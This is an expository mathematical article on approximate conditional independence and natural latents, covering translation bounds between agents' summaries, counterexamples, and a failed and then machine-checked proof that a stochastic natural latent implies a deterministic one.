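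The redundancy error for A counts three times because the argument uses that premise three times. Kenig and Suciu checked by computer that no smaller coefficient follows from Shannon's inequalities. They think neither 3 nor (2ⁿ)! is likely to be the true worst case. Kenig later improved the bound for marginal and saturated premises, but not for arbitrary ones.

### A line and a parabola

Relaxation in the limit has one condition: the implication must also hold for the limit points of the cone, which may not be the entropies of any actual distribution. Some rules hold for every distribution but fail at such limits. Zhang and Yeung proved one in 1997. If A and B are independent, and also independent given C, then

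I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

So if C and D are also independent given A and given B, they are independent.

In *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities* (2012), Kaced and Romashchenko break this rule with a random geometric construction. They take coordinates from a finite number system with q elements, so the plane has q² points. They draw a random non-vertical line C, pick two points A and B on it independently, then pick a random parabola D that meets the line at exactly those points. If A and B coincide, the parabola is tangent to the line there.

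Given the line, the points are independent by construction. Given either point, the line carries no information about the parabola. Without the line, the points are almost independent, but they coincide slightly more often than independent points would, so they share (log₂ q)/q bits. The line and the parabola share (q − 1)/q bits because they always meet, whereas a line and a parabola chosen separately meet only about half the time. For q = 1,009, one premise fails by 0.0099 bits and the other holds exactly. The left side of the inequality is nevertheless 0.999 bits, while the right side is zero.

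Larger values of q reduce the error in the premise but not in the conclusion, as with the noisy coins. This depends on the points having more possible values as q grows. If the number of values of each variable is fixed, small enough errors in the premises do force a small error in the conclusion, because both errors vary continuously over a closed and bounded set of distributions. Limiting the total entropy does not give the same guarantee. Kaced and Romashchenko fix a large q and combine many copies of the example into distributions whose entropies, after rescaling, satisfy the two premises more and more closely. The left side of the inequality stays near 1 bit, while the right side is at most of order (log₂ q)/q. They knew of no practical use of the rule, but warned that such rules could mislead anyone who applied them to data.

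### Checking a derived independence

If every step of the derivation uses only the chain rule, a modeller can get a safe factor by counting how often each premise appears. When the derivation is unclear, programs such as ITIP can test whether an inequality follows from Shannon's list. The modeller can enter the approximate version with a trial value of λ, then lower λ until the test fails. The list grows quickly, to about 50 million inequalities for 20 variables, so this works best for small groups.

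If the derivation uses intersection, one extra measurement can replace it. By the chain rule,

I(X;YW) = I(X;Y) + I(X;W|Y).

The second term is already a premise, so the modeller only needs to measure I(X;Y) in addition. For the noisy coins, it is 0.99 bits. Measuring it is also easier than testing the premises, because it involves two variables instead of three.

Conclusions drawn from rules that go beyond Shannon's inequalities should be tested directly wherever the data allow. Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 samples from the switch-and-coin distribution with ε = 0.01 and applies the standard likelihood-ratio test of independence. The leak in the last premise adds only about 0.4 to the test statistic, and sampling noise adds about 1 on average, while the usual 5 per cent cutoff is at least 3.84. The analyst will normally accept all four premises and infer that C and D are independent.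 But testing C against D on the same samples gives a statistic of about 14, which clearly rejects independence.

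## Whether two agents' summaries of the same data can be translated

The derivation with a factor of 3 used the inequality H(Λ) ≤ H(Λ|A) + H(Λ|B) + I(A;B). Conditioning every term on a second latent extends this inequality to two observers who summarise the same data differently.

Suppose Alice and Bob both study two chunks of gas, X₁ and X₂, and their models agree on the probability of every combination of measurements. Alice might explain the correlation between the chunks with a latent variable for temperature, and Bob with one that lists every molecule in one chunk. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous, in which theories agree on every prediction but differ radically in their internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chose.

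Comparing the latents requires a joint distribution over them. We can get one by sampling the data from the agents' shared distribution, then sampling each latent from the data by its agent's rule. The theorem holds for any joint distribution that preserves each latent's relation to the data.

### A mediator determines what both parts reveal

Let Λ have mediation error ε_med, and let Λ′ have a redundancy error of at most ε_red for each part. Then

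H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, by attaching copies of Λ′ to X₁ and X₂. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses entropies instead, and a proof of that kind takes four lines:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁)

≤ I(Λ′X₂;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁)

= I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂) + H(Λ′|X₁)

≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂) + H(Λ′|X₁).

The first line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part X₁ would resolve and the part that would remain. The second adds X₂ to one side of the mutual information and stops conditioning the entropy on Λ, and neither change can reduce the term it affects. The third applies the chain rule. The last line holds because X₁ cannot reveal more about Λ′ than X₂ leaves unknown.

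Intuitively, Λ carries all the information that the two parts share. Each part contains Λ′, so Λ must contain it too. No step takes the square root of an error or multiplies it by a factor that depends on the size of the system.

### The smallest mediator and the largest shared variable

A natural latent can be either Λ or Λ′ in the theorem. If it is Λ′, every mediator nearly determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. For example, Bob's list of molecules mediates between the chunks, and the temperature can be computed from it. If the natural latent is Λ, it nearly determines every variable that both parts reveal, so it is also the largest such variable. For example, both parts reveal whether the gas is hotter than 20 degrees, and the temperature determines this. Given two natural latents for the same data, either can be Λ and the other Λ′, so each determines the other to within ε_med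 + 2ε_red.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* identifies these two extremes, in the exact case, as the Gács–Körner common information and the Wyner common information. The first is the entropy of the largest variable that both parts determine with certainty, and the second is the fewest bits about the data that an exact mediator can carry. An exact natural latent exists only when the two are equal. For a fair coin and a copy that is wrong one time in ten, the Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and the Wyner common information is 0.87 bits.

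Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, including a copy of X₁ or a copy of X₂. If Alice's latent must always follow from Bob's to within δ bits, it must therefore follow from each of X₁ and X₂ alone to within δ, which are the two redundancy conditions. Conversely, redundancy errors of δ guarantee a translation to within 2δ from any exact mediator, so the necessary and sufficient conditions differ by a factor of two. Alice's latent must also be required to mediate, because otherwise a constant would satisfy the conditions.

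### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to their coin of unknown bias. Λ is the bias and Λ′ is the median of the first 1,000 flips, which is their majority face. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The value of ε_red is 0.058 bits, as calculated earlier. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

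The last line of the proof has a separate term for each part. One term is zero here because the first batch determines its own median, so the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits. The simple guarantee is therefore about three times the true value, which is good for a bound that uses so little information about the coin.

This translation works in only one direction. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, mostly because both reflect the same bias, and about 2.9 of those bits remain after conditioning on the median of the first batch. The median is not a mediator, so an agent who tracks only the median cannot reconstruct the bias.

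Longer batches do not make the bias fully redundant either. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) explains that a second run as long as the first halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information at any length. This half bit is the redundancy error in its lenient form, which lets the latent contain noise. Allowing some mediation error reduces this error. For two variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, the best compromise makes all three errors equal, at about 0.21 bits when the variables are almost identical. Better measurements increase the information that the latent conveys but do not push the errors below this floor, so the translation error shrinks relative to that information but never reaches zero.

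### Many observables

If each observable alone nearly determines Λ′, the number of observables doesn't matter, since the proof can use any two. But a single coin flip gives little information about the coin's bias. For n observables, *Minimal motivation of natural latents* therefore derives the weaker condition that any n − 1 of them together must determine Alice's latent. The argument is the same as before, because Bob may choose all the observables but one as his latent, which always mediates.

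Under the weaker condition the bound grows with n. The proof now goes through the observables one at a time, and each can add its own redundancy error and a further mediation error:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (n − 1)ε_med + nε_red.

For a single batch of 1,000 flips, let Λ′ record whether there were more than 500 heads. Any 999 of the flips determine Λ′ unless exactly 500 of them are heads. That happens one time in 1,000, and the last flip is then about equally likely to be heads or tails, so the redundancy error is 0.001 bits. The bound is 1,000 times that, or 1 bit. A yes-or-no latent can't contain more than 1 bit, so the bound guarantees nothing.

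Grouping the first 500 flips into one observable and the last 500 into another lowers the bound to 0.082 bits. Each half leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, which is 41 times the earlier error, but the bound now adds only two such errors. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this grouping in general.

### A line of agents

Suppose a line of agents all make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a natural latent with errors of at most ε_med and ε_red. Successive scientific theories could form such a line, if each predicts the old observations correctly and explains them with new concepts. Translating from the third agent's latent to the first's by way of the second gives

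H(Λ₁|Λ₃) ≤ H(Λ₁|Λ₂) + H(Λ₂|Λ₃) ≤ 2(ε_med + 2ε_red).

With m translations the bound is m(ε_med + 2ε_red), so the errors add.

The theorem also applies directly to the two ends of the line. The last agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and both parts reveal the first agent's latent, so

H(Λ₁|Λₘ₊₁) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

however many agents stand between them. If both errors are 0.01 bits and there are 20 translations, adding them up gives 0.6 bits and the direct bound gives 0.03.

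The ten noisy copies of a coin flip lost nearly all the original information because each was made only from the previous copy, whereas here every agent's latent is tied to the same data. The best guess at a variable is wrong with a probability of at most half its conditional entropy in bits, so translating directly between the two ends gives an error at most 1.5 per cent of the time. If the message instead passes through 20 translators who each see only the previous translator's output, the bound rises to 30 per cent.

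The direct bound also requires the first and last agents to share the two observables. If Alice and Bob have observed the same gas, and Bob and Carol the same coin, then Alice and Carol share no pair of observables. Any translation between them has to go through a latent of Bob's that works for both sets of data, and the errors of the two steps add.

### Tiny mixtures

So far the agents' predictions have agreed exactly. Real agents learn from different samples, so their predictions differ at least slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2024) showed that a small difference in predictions, measured by KL divergence, does not guarantee a small added error.

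The counterexample is a channel that takes a random million-bit string X₁ and outputs another million-bit string X₂. X₂ equals X₁ if the channel works, and is random and independent of X₁ if the channel is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the channel works | 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
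| Latent | X₁ | empty |
| Mediation error | 0 | about 2⁻³⁰ bits |
| Larger redundancy error | about 2⁻³⁰ bits | 0 |
| Information about X₁ | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |

Both latents are natural to within a billionth of a bit. Alice's is slightly imperfect because X₂ fails to reveal the million bits one time in 2⁵⁰, and Bob's is slightly imperfect because the strings might be equal. Each agent gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent contains a million bits that Bob's lacks.

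For strings of N bits and a doubt of 2⁻ᵏ, the latents' errors are about N/2ᵏ, the divergence is about k, and the gap between the latents is N. If k = 2 log₂ N, the errors are about 1/N, so they shrink as N grows, while the gap equals 2^(k/2) and so grows exponentially in the divergence.

Fifty bits is small compared with the two million bits of data, but not by the standards of the earlier sections. Alice is nearly certain that the strings match and Bob is nearly certain that they don't, so the total variation distance between their predictions is almost 1. The example therefore doesn't show what happens when the agents make nearly the same predictions.

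### How close the predictions must be

A continuity bound gives a partial answer. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, proved that if two joint distributions are within total variation distance t, the conditional entropy of a variable with K values differs between them by at most

t · log₂(K − 1) + h(t),

where h(t) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability t. The bound holds for t up to 1 − 1/K, and the number of values of the conditioning variable doesn't matter.

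Suppose Alice's latent has K values. If she applies her rule to data from Bob's distribution, each of her redundancy errors rises by at most this amount. Bob's latent mediates under his own distribution, so the theorem gives

H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red + 2[t · log₂(K − 1) + h(t)].

When t = 0.001, disagreement about the data adds at most 0.023 bits for a yes-or-no latent, but could add about 2,000 bits for a million-bit latent.

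A milder version of the channel shows that the dependence on size is real. Alice's doubt stays at 2⁻⁵⁰, but Bob now thinks the channel fails one time in 5,000. The KL divergence between them is below 0.01 bits in either direction. Alice's latent is still X₁. Bob's is the string if input and output match, and the word "failure" if they don't. His latent is natural to within 0.003 bits. Under Bob's distribution, X₁ has 200 bits of uncertainty given his latent, because one time in 5,000 his latent contains no information about a million-bit string.

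In the other 4,999 cases, the two latents agree perfectly. An average in bits makes this translation look bad because a rare failure loses so much, but the translation would satisfy someone who cares about how often it is right. In the original example, by contrast, translation fails almost every time under Bob's distribution.

### Ways round the problem

*Minimal motivation* calls tiny mixtures the "main remaining loophole" in the argument for natural latents, and notes that the two agents could settle such differences by experiment because their predictions differ. If the channel either works or is broken for good, a single use is enough. A mismatch proves to Alice that it is broken, and a match is such strong evidence that Bob must conclude it works. The test doesn't help agents who have to communicate before they can run it.

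*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* offers three theoretical remedies. One is to replace KL divergence with a measure under which Alice's and Bob's distributions are far apart. Wentworth is reluctant because he wants to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which requires information-theoretic bounds.

For one family of neural networks, however, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) finds a measure of closeness between models' predictions that does imply similar representations. These networks, which include image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, give each input and each label a vector and make a label more probable the better the two vectors align. If two such models make identical predictions and their vectors span the whole space, a linear map converts one model's input vectors into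 the other's. But predictions that are nearly identical as measured by KL divergence don't guarantee such a map. The proof makes a second model by rearranging the first model's label vectors, then lengthens the label vectors in both. Both models become almost certain of the same labels, so the KL divergence goes to zero, but their input vectors stay fixed and no linear map connects them.

Nielsen and colleagues also saw this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some networks classified about equally well but had substantially different representations. The paper proposes a different distance that compares the logarithms of probabilities, so it reflects the relative odds of two very unlikely labels, which barely affect KL divergence. Closeness in this distance does limit how much the representations can differ. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer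 in this distance and had more similar representations.

Wentworth's next remedy is to require a more robust latent, the list of values obtained by resampling each observable Xᵢ from its distribution conditional on the observed values of all the others. For Bob this latent is almost always noise, and for Alice it is almost always two copies of the string. The two latents still differ by about a million bits of information, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the data. An addition to the post proves that, with n observables, Alice's and Bob's rules for drawing the latent from the data differ by at most nD, where D is the divergence between their predictions. Each observable contributes at most D to the total. For the channel this bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. Wentworth considers the factor n mediocre and expects that a better proof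 could improve it a great deal.

*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent stays natural when the weights of a mixture change slightly, it is also natural for each component, with an error at most 1/α times as large, where α is the component's weight. For Alice's latent and the broken channel, 1/α is 2⁵⁰, so an error of a billionth of a bit in the mixture allows an error of a million bits in the component. X₂ does leave about a million bits of X₁ unknown when the channel is broken. Bob's latent from the milder example, which records the string if there is a match and "failure" otherwise, has a redundancy error of at most 1 bit for any mixture of the two channels, and far less for both agents in the original example. If both agents used it, their latents would be identical.

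One reader of the original post suggested that realistic agents do something similar by keeping a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and assigning each set a probability. The reader also doubted that robustness is always desirable, because a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain.

Wentworth's last proposal defines natural latents by the true distribution of the environment, which both agents try to learn. The agreement is then exact by definition, but neither agent can directly check whether a latent is natural, because neither knows that distribution.

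*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* drops the assumption that the two agents share a distribution. Instead, they observe the same strings of data and look for the shortest programs that output them. A latent mediates if, together with separate noise for each string, it gives a nearly shortest description of all the data. It is redundant if it is part of a nearly shortest description of each string alone. If two latents each meet both conditions, a short program converts either one into the other, with an error that depends on how far the descriptions are from the shortest possible, plus a logarithmic term. This could explain how a customer can point at an unfamiliar drink, ask for "one of those" and get what he expected, since he and the bartender have compressed the same examples in the same way. But no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, and the theorem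 applies only if both agents have seen the same strings.

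## Replacing a noisy summary with a deterministic one

The translation theorem applies to latents that each part of the data nearly determines. Many good summaries don't meet this condition, because they contain noise that no part of the data reveals. If we could always replace such a summary with a nearly noiseless one while adding little error, the theorem would cover these cases too. The first published proof that this is always possible relied on a step that can multiply an error by any amount, but the conclusion turned out to be true.

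### What noise costs

Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent deterministic if its strict redundancy errors, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), are small. They call it stochastic if its lenient redundancy errors, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂), are small. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, because the lenient errors never exceed the strict ones. The reverse is false, because appending random digits to a stochastic natural latent increases its strict errors without changing its lenient ones.

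Stochastic latents also have a weaker guarantee. If Alice and Bob each have one, Bob would learn almost nothing new about the data from Alice's, but he may be unable to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell based an early paper on stochastic latents and later blamed them for an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout it.

The bias of a coin, recorded to ten decimal places, is a stochastic natural latent for two batches of 1,000 flips, with the half-bit redundancy errors found earlier. But a single batch leaves about 29 bits of the recorded bias unknown, nearly all of them in the later decimals. To get a deterministic latent, we can use the number of heads in the first batch, rounded to one of about 20 bands. The bands are about 77 heads wide near the middle of the range and narrower towards the ends, where the counts vary less. Approximate errors in bits, using the lenient redundancy errors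 for the bias and the strict ones for the rest, are:

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, batch 1 | Redundancy, batch 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Exact count in batch 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Banded count in batch 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |

Wider bands are easier to guess from the second batch but leave more dependence between the batches. This trade-off is milder for a noisy latent. Adding a little noise to the bias gives the compromise described earlier for Gaussian variables, with three errors of about 0.21 bits each, or 0.62 in total. The banded count therefore has about twice the error of the best noisy summary of this kind. The open question was whether the factor must be much larger for some distributions.

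### The first proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error of roughly ε. They suggested that a bound of 2ε or 3ε would be fine, and they wanted it to hold for large errors as well as small ones.

The replacement is easy when all three errors of a stochastic natural latent are zero. The values of X₁ and X₂ then fall into blocks, where each value belongs to one block and the two variables are independent within a block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and any noise in the original latent is irrelevant. With small errors, the blocks can blur into one another, as they do for the coin, and there may be no obvious way to separate them.

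In August 2025 they published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It transforms the latent in three stages:

1. Resample the latent. Discard Λ and draw a replacement Λ′ from P(Λ|X₂), looking only at X₂. By construction, X₁ then reveals nothing more about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The other two errors were supposed to be at most 9ε.
2. Improve the result until it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no error can fall without another rising. If X₂ still has zero redundancy error, any two values of the latent that can occur with the same value of X₂ now imply the same distribution for X₁.
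3. Merge such values. This makes no error worse, and the merged latent is a function of X₂ alone.

X₂ determines the final latent Λ, so the strict redundancy error for X₁, H(Λ|X₁), equals the lenient error, I(Λ;X₂|X₁), which is at most 9ε. The second and third stages add no error, so the factor of 9 comes entirely from resampling.

In the discussion of that proof, a reader illustrated the stages with the temperature of a bathroom, which affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Resampling draws a new temperature given the state of the mirror, and merging then leaves two groups of temperatures, one where the mirror fogs and one where it doesn't. This works only if goose pimples appear at nearly the same temperatures as one of the groups. One of the proof's creators explained there that the resampling stage was essential, because Pareto optimal latents found without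 it often lacked the structure that merging requires.

### The step that fails

The bound for resampling came from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Its argument first replaces Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies the redundancy errors by p both before and after resampling, so their ratio stays the same. A bound proved for tiny errors would therefore hold for all errors.

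For tiny errors, the argument approximates KL divergence by a squared distance:

D(P||Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

with D measured in natural units instead of bits. The square root of the sum is the Hellinger distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. Three steps of length at most √(ε/2) lead from the distribution of the resampled latent to the prediction that X₁ alone gives of it. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long, and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

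Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October 2025 after working through the proof for about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The approximation comes from a Taylor expansion, which is accurate only if the ratio of P(x) to Q(x) is close to 1 for every outcome that matters. A small total divergence doesn't guarantee this, because making Λ mostly blank shrinks P(x) and Q(x) together, so their ratio stays the same however small the errors become.

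For a single outcome, the expansion replaces P ln(P/Q) − P + Q with 2(√P − √Q)². If the outcome is a million times more likely under P than under Q, the first expression is 6.4 times the second. Dividing both probabilities by a thousand divides both expressions by a thousand, so the factor is still 6.4. The neglected terms do vanish as the probability multiplying them shrinks, as Wentworth and Lorell at first hoped, but the terms that the argument keeps vanish at the same rate.

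Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. Lorell then extended it to a family of distributions in which the ratio has no upper limit.

A smaller example shows the cause. Let X₁ record whether a machine has a fault and X₂ whether a sensor raises an alarm. The sensor never misses a fault. It raises an alarm in one check in 10,000, and 1% of its alarms are false. Λ is an inspector's log of a randomly chosen 1% of the real faults.

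The log depends only on the faults, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) is zero. The other redundancy error, I(Λ;X₁|X₂), is about 14 billionths of a bit, because someone who knows only that there was an alarm cannot rule out that it was false. Resampling the log from the alarms alone gives a new log, Λ′, which notes slightly under one alarm in a hundred, including some false ones. An entry in Λ′ when there is no fault means there was a false alarm. That had a probability of only one in a million, so the entry provides about 20 bits of information about the sensor. Such entries are very rare, so the new error, I(Λ′;X₂|X₁), is still only about 197 billionths of a bit, but this is 13.7 times the old one. If alarms of both kinds become a thousand times rarer, the ratio rises to about 20, and it keeps growing as they become rarer still.

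(The theorem assumed that every combination of values is possible, which is not true here. Giving the missing combinations minute probabilities satisfies the assumption and barely changes the ratio.)

Numerical tests had seemed to support the theorem. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* reported a search in which the new error was at most about 4 times the sum of the old ones, within the proven limit of 4.5. The worst cases put almost all the probability on one outcome, and one of the later counterexamples used probabilities near 10⁻⁹⁰. Both pairs of researchers had seen such results and suspected rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood ruled these out by recomputing the example with high-precision arithmetic.

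### Chaining two redundancy conditions

A weaker claim about resampling is true. Define three distributions that keep the data as they are and change only the latent:

Q₁ = P(x₁,x₂) P(λ|x₁)

Q₂ = P(x₁,x₂) P(λ|x₂)

R = P(x₁,x₂) Σ P(x₂′|x₁) P(λ|x₂′), summing over x₂′.

Q₁ draws the latent from X₁ alone and Q₂ draws it from X₂ alone. R applies both changes, first drawing the latent from X₂ and then redrawing it from X₁. Wentworth and Lorell proved, with some help from a language model, that the errors add:

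D(P||R) ≤ D(P||Q₁) + D(P||Q₂).

The proof first splits the left side exactly:

D(P||R) = D(P||Q₁) + D(Q₁||R).

This works because Q₁ and R both give the latent a distribution that depends only on x₁. The logarithm of Q₁/R is therefore a function of x₁ and λ. P and Q₁ give that pair the same joint distribution, so the logarithm has the same average under both.

It remains to show that D(Q₁||R) is at most D(P||Q₂). For a given x₁, Q₁ assigns λ the average of P(λ|x₁,x₂) over x₂, while R assigns it the average of P(λ|x₂), with the same weights P(x₂|x₁). The log-sum inequality states that, for non-negative numbers aᵢ and bᵢ,

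Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ (Σ aᵢ) log(Σ aᵢ / Σ bᵢ).

Let aᵢ = P(x₂|x₁)P(λ|x₁,x₂) and bᵢ = P(x₂|x₁)P(λ|x₂), with one term for each value of x₂. After averaging over x₁ and summing over λ, the left side is D(P||Q₂) and the right side is D(Q₁||R). In other words, averaging two sets of distributions with the same weights cannot increase the divergence between them.

For the inspector's log, D(P||Q₁) is zero and D(P||Q₂) is 14 billionths of a bit, so D(P||R) is at most 14 billionths. The failed theorem was about D(Q₂||R), which is 197 billionths. Both R and Q₂ are close to the original distribution P in bits, but R is not close to Q₂. The false log entries barely affect the divergence from P because they never occur under P, but they contribute to the divergence from Q₂ at their full frequency. The rebuilt Markov chain did not have this problem because each of its errors was an average over the true distribution.

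Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a similar result for any two diagrams that a distribution approximately satisfies. Lorell's numerical tests refuted this for arbitrary diagrams, but the version for one redundancy condition and the mediation condition passed. Redundancy conditions are easier because the distribution of the data never changes, so imposing one only averages the latent's probabilities. Imposing other diagrams can involve dividing by a probability that has changed, and if that probability is small, the division can magnify a small difference.

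### Resampling under other measures

Resampling does preserve the errors if we measure them differently. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, replaced each KL divergence with the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance. Write ε₁ and ε₂ for the original redundancy errors measured this way, from P to Q₁ and from P to Q₂. The triangle inequality limits the distance from Q₂ to Q₁ to √ε₂ + √ε₁, and the averaging argument limits the distance from Q₁ to R to √ε₂. After resampling from X₂, the remaining redundancy error is therefore at most

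(2√ε₂ + √ε₁)².

The same bound holds for the mediation error, with the original mediation error in place of ε₁. If all the original errors are ε, each new one is at most 9ε, which matches the factor stated in the failed theorem. For the inspector's log, resampling now only doubles the error, because the Jensen-Shannon distance counts an outcome that is rare under one distribution and common under the other, whichever of the two it is rare under.

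This didn't repair the August proof, whose later stages minimised errors in bits. Lorell was unsure whether to abandon KL divergence altogether. A commenter on the post argued for keeping it because it measures how many extra bits a mind needs when it compresses and predicts its observations with the wrong distribution. In the commenter's view, this inefficiency is the reason to expect different minds to find the same abstractions.

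An older theorem, from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, uses resampling with errors measured in bits, but it requires at least three observables. Its new latent is the list of resampled observables that Wentworth suggested as a remedy for tiny mixtures. If there is a natural latent about which each observable alone gives nearly as much information as all the data, the list is also natural, and its errors are at most 9 times one of that latent's errors plus 7 times the other. The proof keeps the data, the old latent and the resampled list in one joint distribution and combines diagrams over it. In a test with 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, the quantity itself had a redundancy error of 2.139 bits for a randomly chosen measurement, and the list had 2.131. But the list is noisy, so even with three observables the theorem doesn't produce a deterministic latent.

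### Looking for a bad case

Without the resampling step, the conjecture remained open. Harwood and Gillen searched for distributions in which the sum of the three errors is much larger for every deterministic latent than for the best stochastic one.

In their worst case for binary variables, X₁ and X₂ are fair coins that disagree 11 per cent of the time. A constant latent leaves all 0.5 bits of mutual information between them. A copy of either coin mediates perfectly, but 0.5 bits of uncertainty about it remain given the other coin. No other function of the two coins has a smaller total error. Now consider a noisy latent that shows the coins' common face with probability 0.945 when they agree, the opposite face otherwise, and a random face when they disagree. It has a mediation error of about 0.08 bits and two redundancy errors of about 0.10 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The smallest deterministic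 total is 1.82 times as large.

When each coin is fair, Harwood and Gillen derived the noisy latent's formula and proved that small changes cannot improve it, but they did not prove that it is the best possible. Changing the coins' biases gave no larger ratio. For variables with three values, a long automated search found ratios clustering around 1.79. A few results looked worse because the optimiser had stopped at a poor solution, which happened more often as the variables grew.

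The constant and the two copies aren't enough to prove the conjecture. One reader gave the example of two random 2k-bit strings that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent, but the constant and both copies have errors of k bits. Harwood and Gillen also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of its components' errors. Proving the conjecture requires a bound in the other direction, showing that the mixture cannot be much better than its components.

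### A universal constant

In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell posted a proof of the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any two variables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function g of the data satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|g) + H(g|X₁) + H(g|X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ].

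C doesn't depend on the number of values. Lorell's first proof gave C = 1,771, and contributors using AI models reduced this to 698 and then to 96. Lorell described the argument as too ugly to present and didn't write it out in prose. A reader who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture connected that statement to Lorell's proof with a little extra code, and the result passed a stricter checker. This guards against the models' proof being of a subtly different theorem.

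The true constant is probably much smaller than 96. Lorell's experiments suggested about 1.84, but another contributor found that it must be at least 1.948. This is higher than every value Harwood and Gillen found, so searches over two-valued and three-valued variables underestimate the worst case.

The theorem's practical use depends on the size of C. For the two batches of coin flips, whose blurred bias has a total error of 0.62 bits, C = 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 60 bits. Even a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits, and the banded count has 1.25. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.01 bits, the noisy latent's total error must be at most about 0.0001 bits if C = 96, but could be as high as 0.005 bits if C were 2.

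The theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find g either. For small variables, one can try every grouping of the joint outcomes. Two three-valued variables have nine joint outcomes and 21,147 groupings, but two four-valued variables have about 10 billion groupings. Lorell hopes for a constructive proof, and for a simpler one that explains why the result is true.

Another contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, proved a version in Lean for any number of observables. Its redundancy conditions range from the strongest, where each observable alone reveals the latent, to the weakest, where all but one together reveal it. The constant depends on the number of observables, and the original error is a sum of KL divergences.

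Lorell's theorem compares only the starting latent with the best final one, so it can hold even when a particular route between them fails. For example, resampling the inspector's log multiplies a redundancy error by 13.7, and a proof that bounds each step separately would have to include that factor. But the log was a poor summary from the start, because it misses 99 faults in 100, so its mediation error is about 0.0014 bits. Whether the machine has a fault is a much better deterministic latent, with a total error of 0.000008 bits. When a step in a chain of approximations has no bound, it is therefore still worth checking whether the endpoint can be bounded directly.

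### Holding the mediation error fixed

Because the theorem bounds a sum, g may have a larger mediation error than Λ as long as the total stays within the limit. One contributor wanted a stronger version, in which g mediates at least as well as Λ and has redundancy errors at most a constant times larger. The AI model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample.

Let X₁ be a fair coin and X₂ a copy that is wrong with probability q. With probability s the latent shows X₁, and otherwise it is blank. Its errors are

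I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = (1 − s) · I(X₁;X₂)

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = s · h(q)

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0,

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. A constant has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), which is slightly too large for any s above zero. Every other function of the two coins has redundancy errors that add up to at least h(q), and a copy of X₁ achieves this minimum. The best permitted function therefore has 1/s times the redundancy error of the noisy latent, and this ratio grows without limit as s shrinks.

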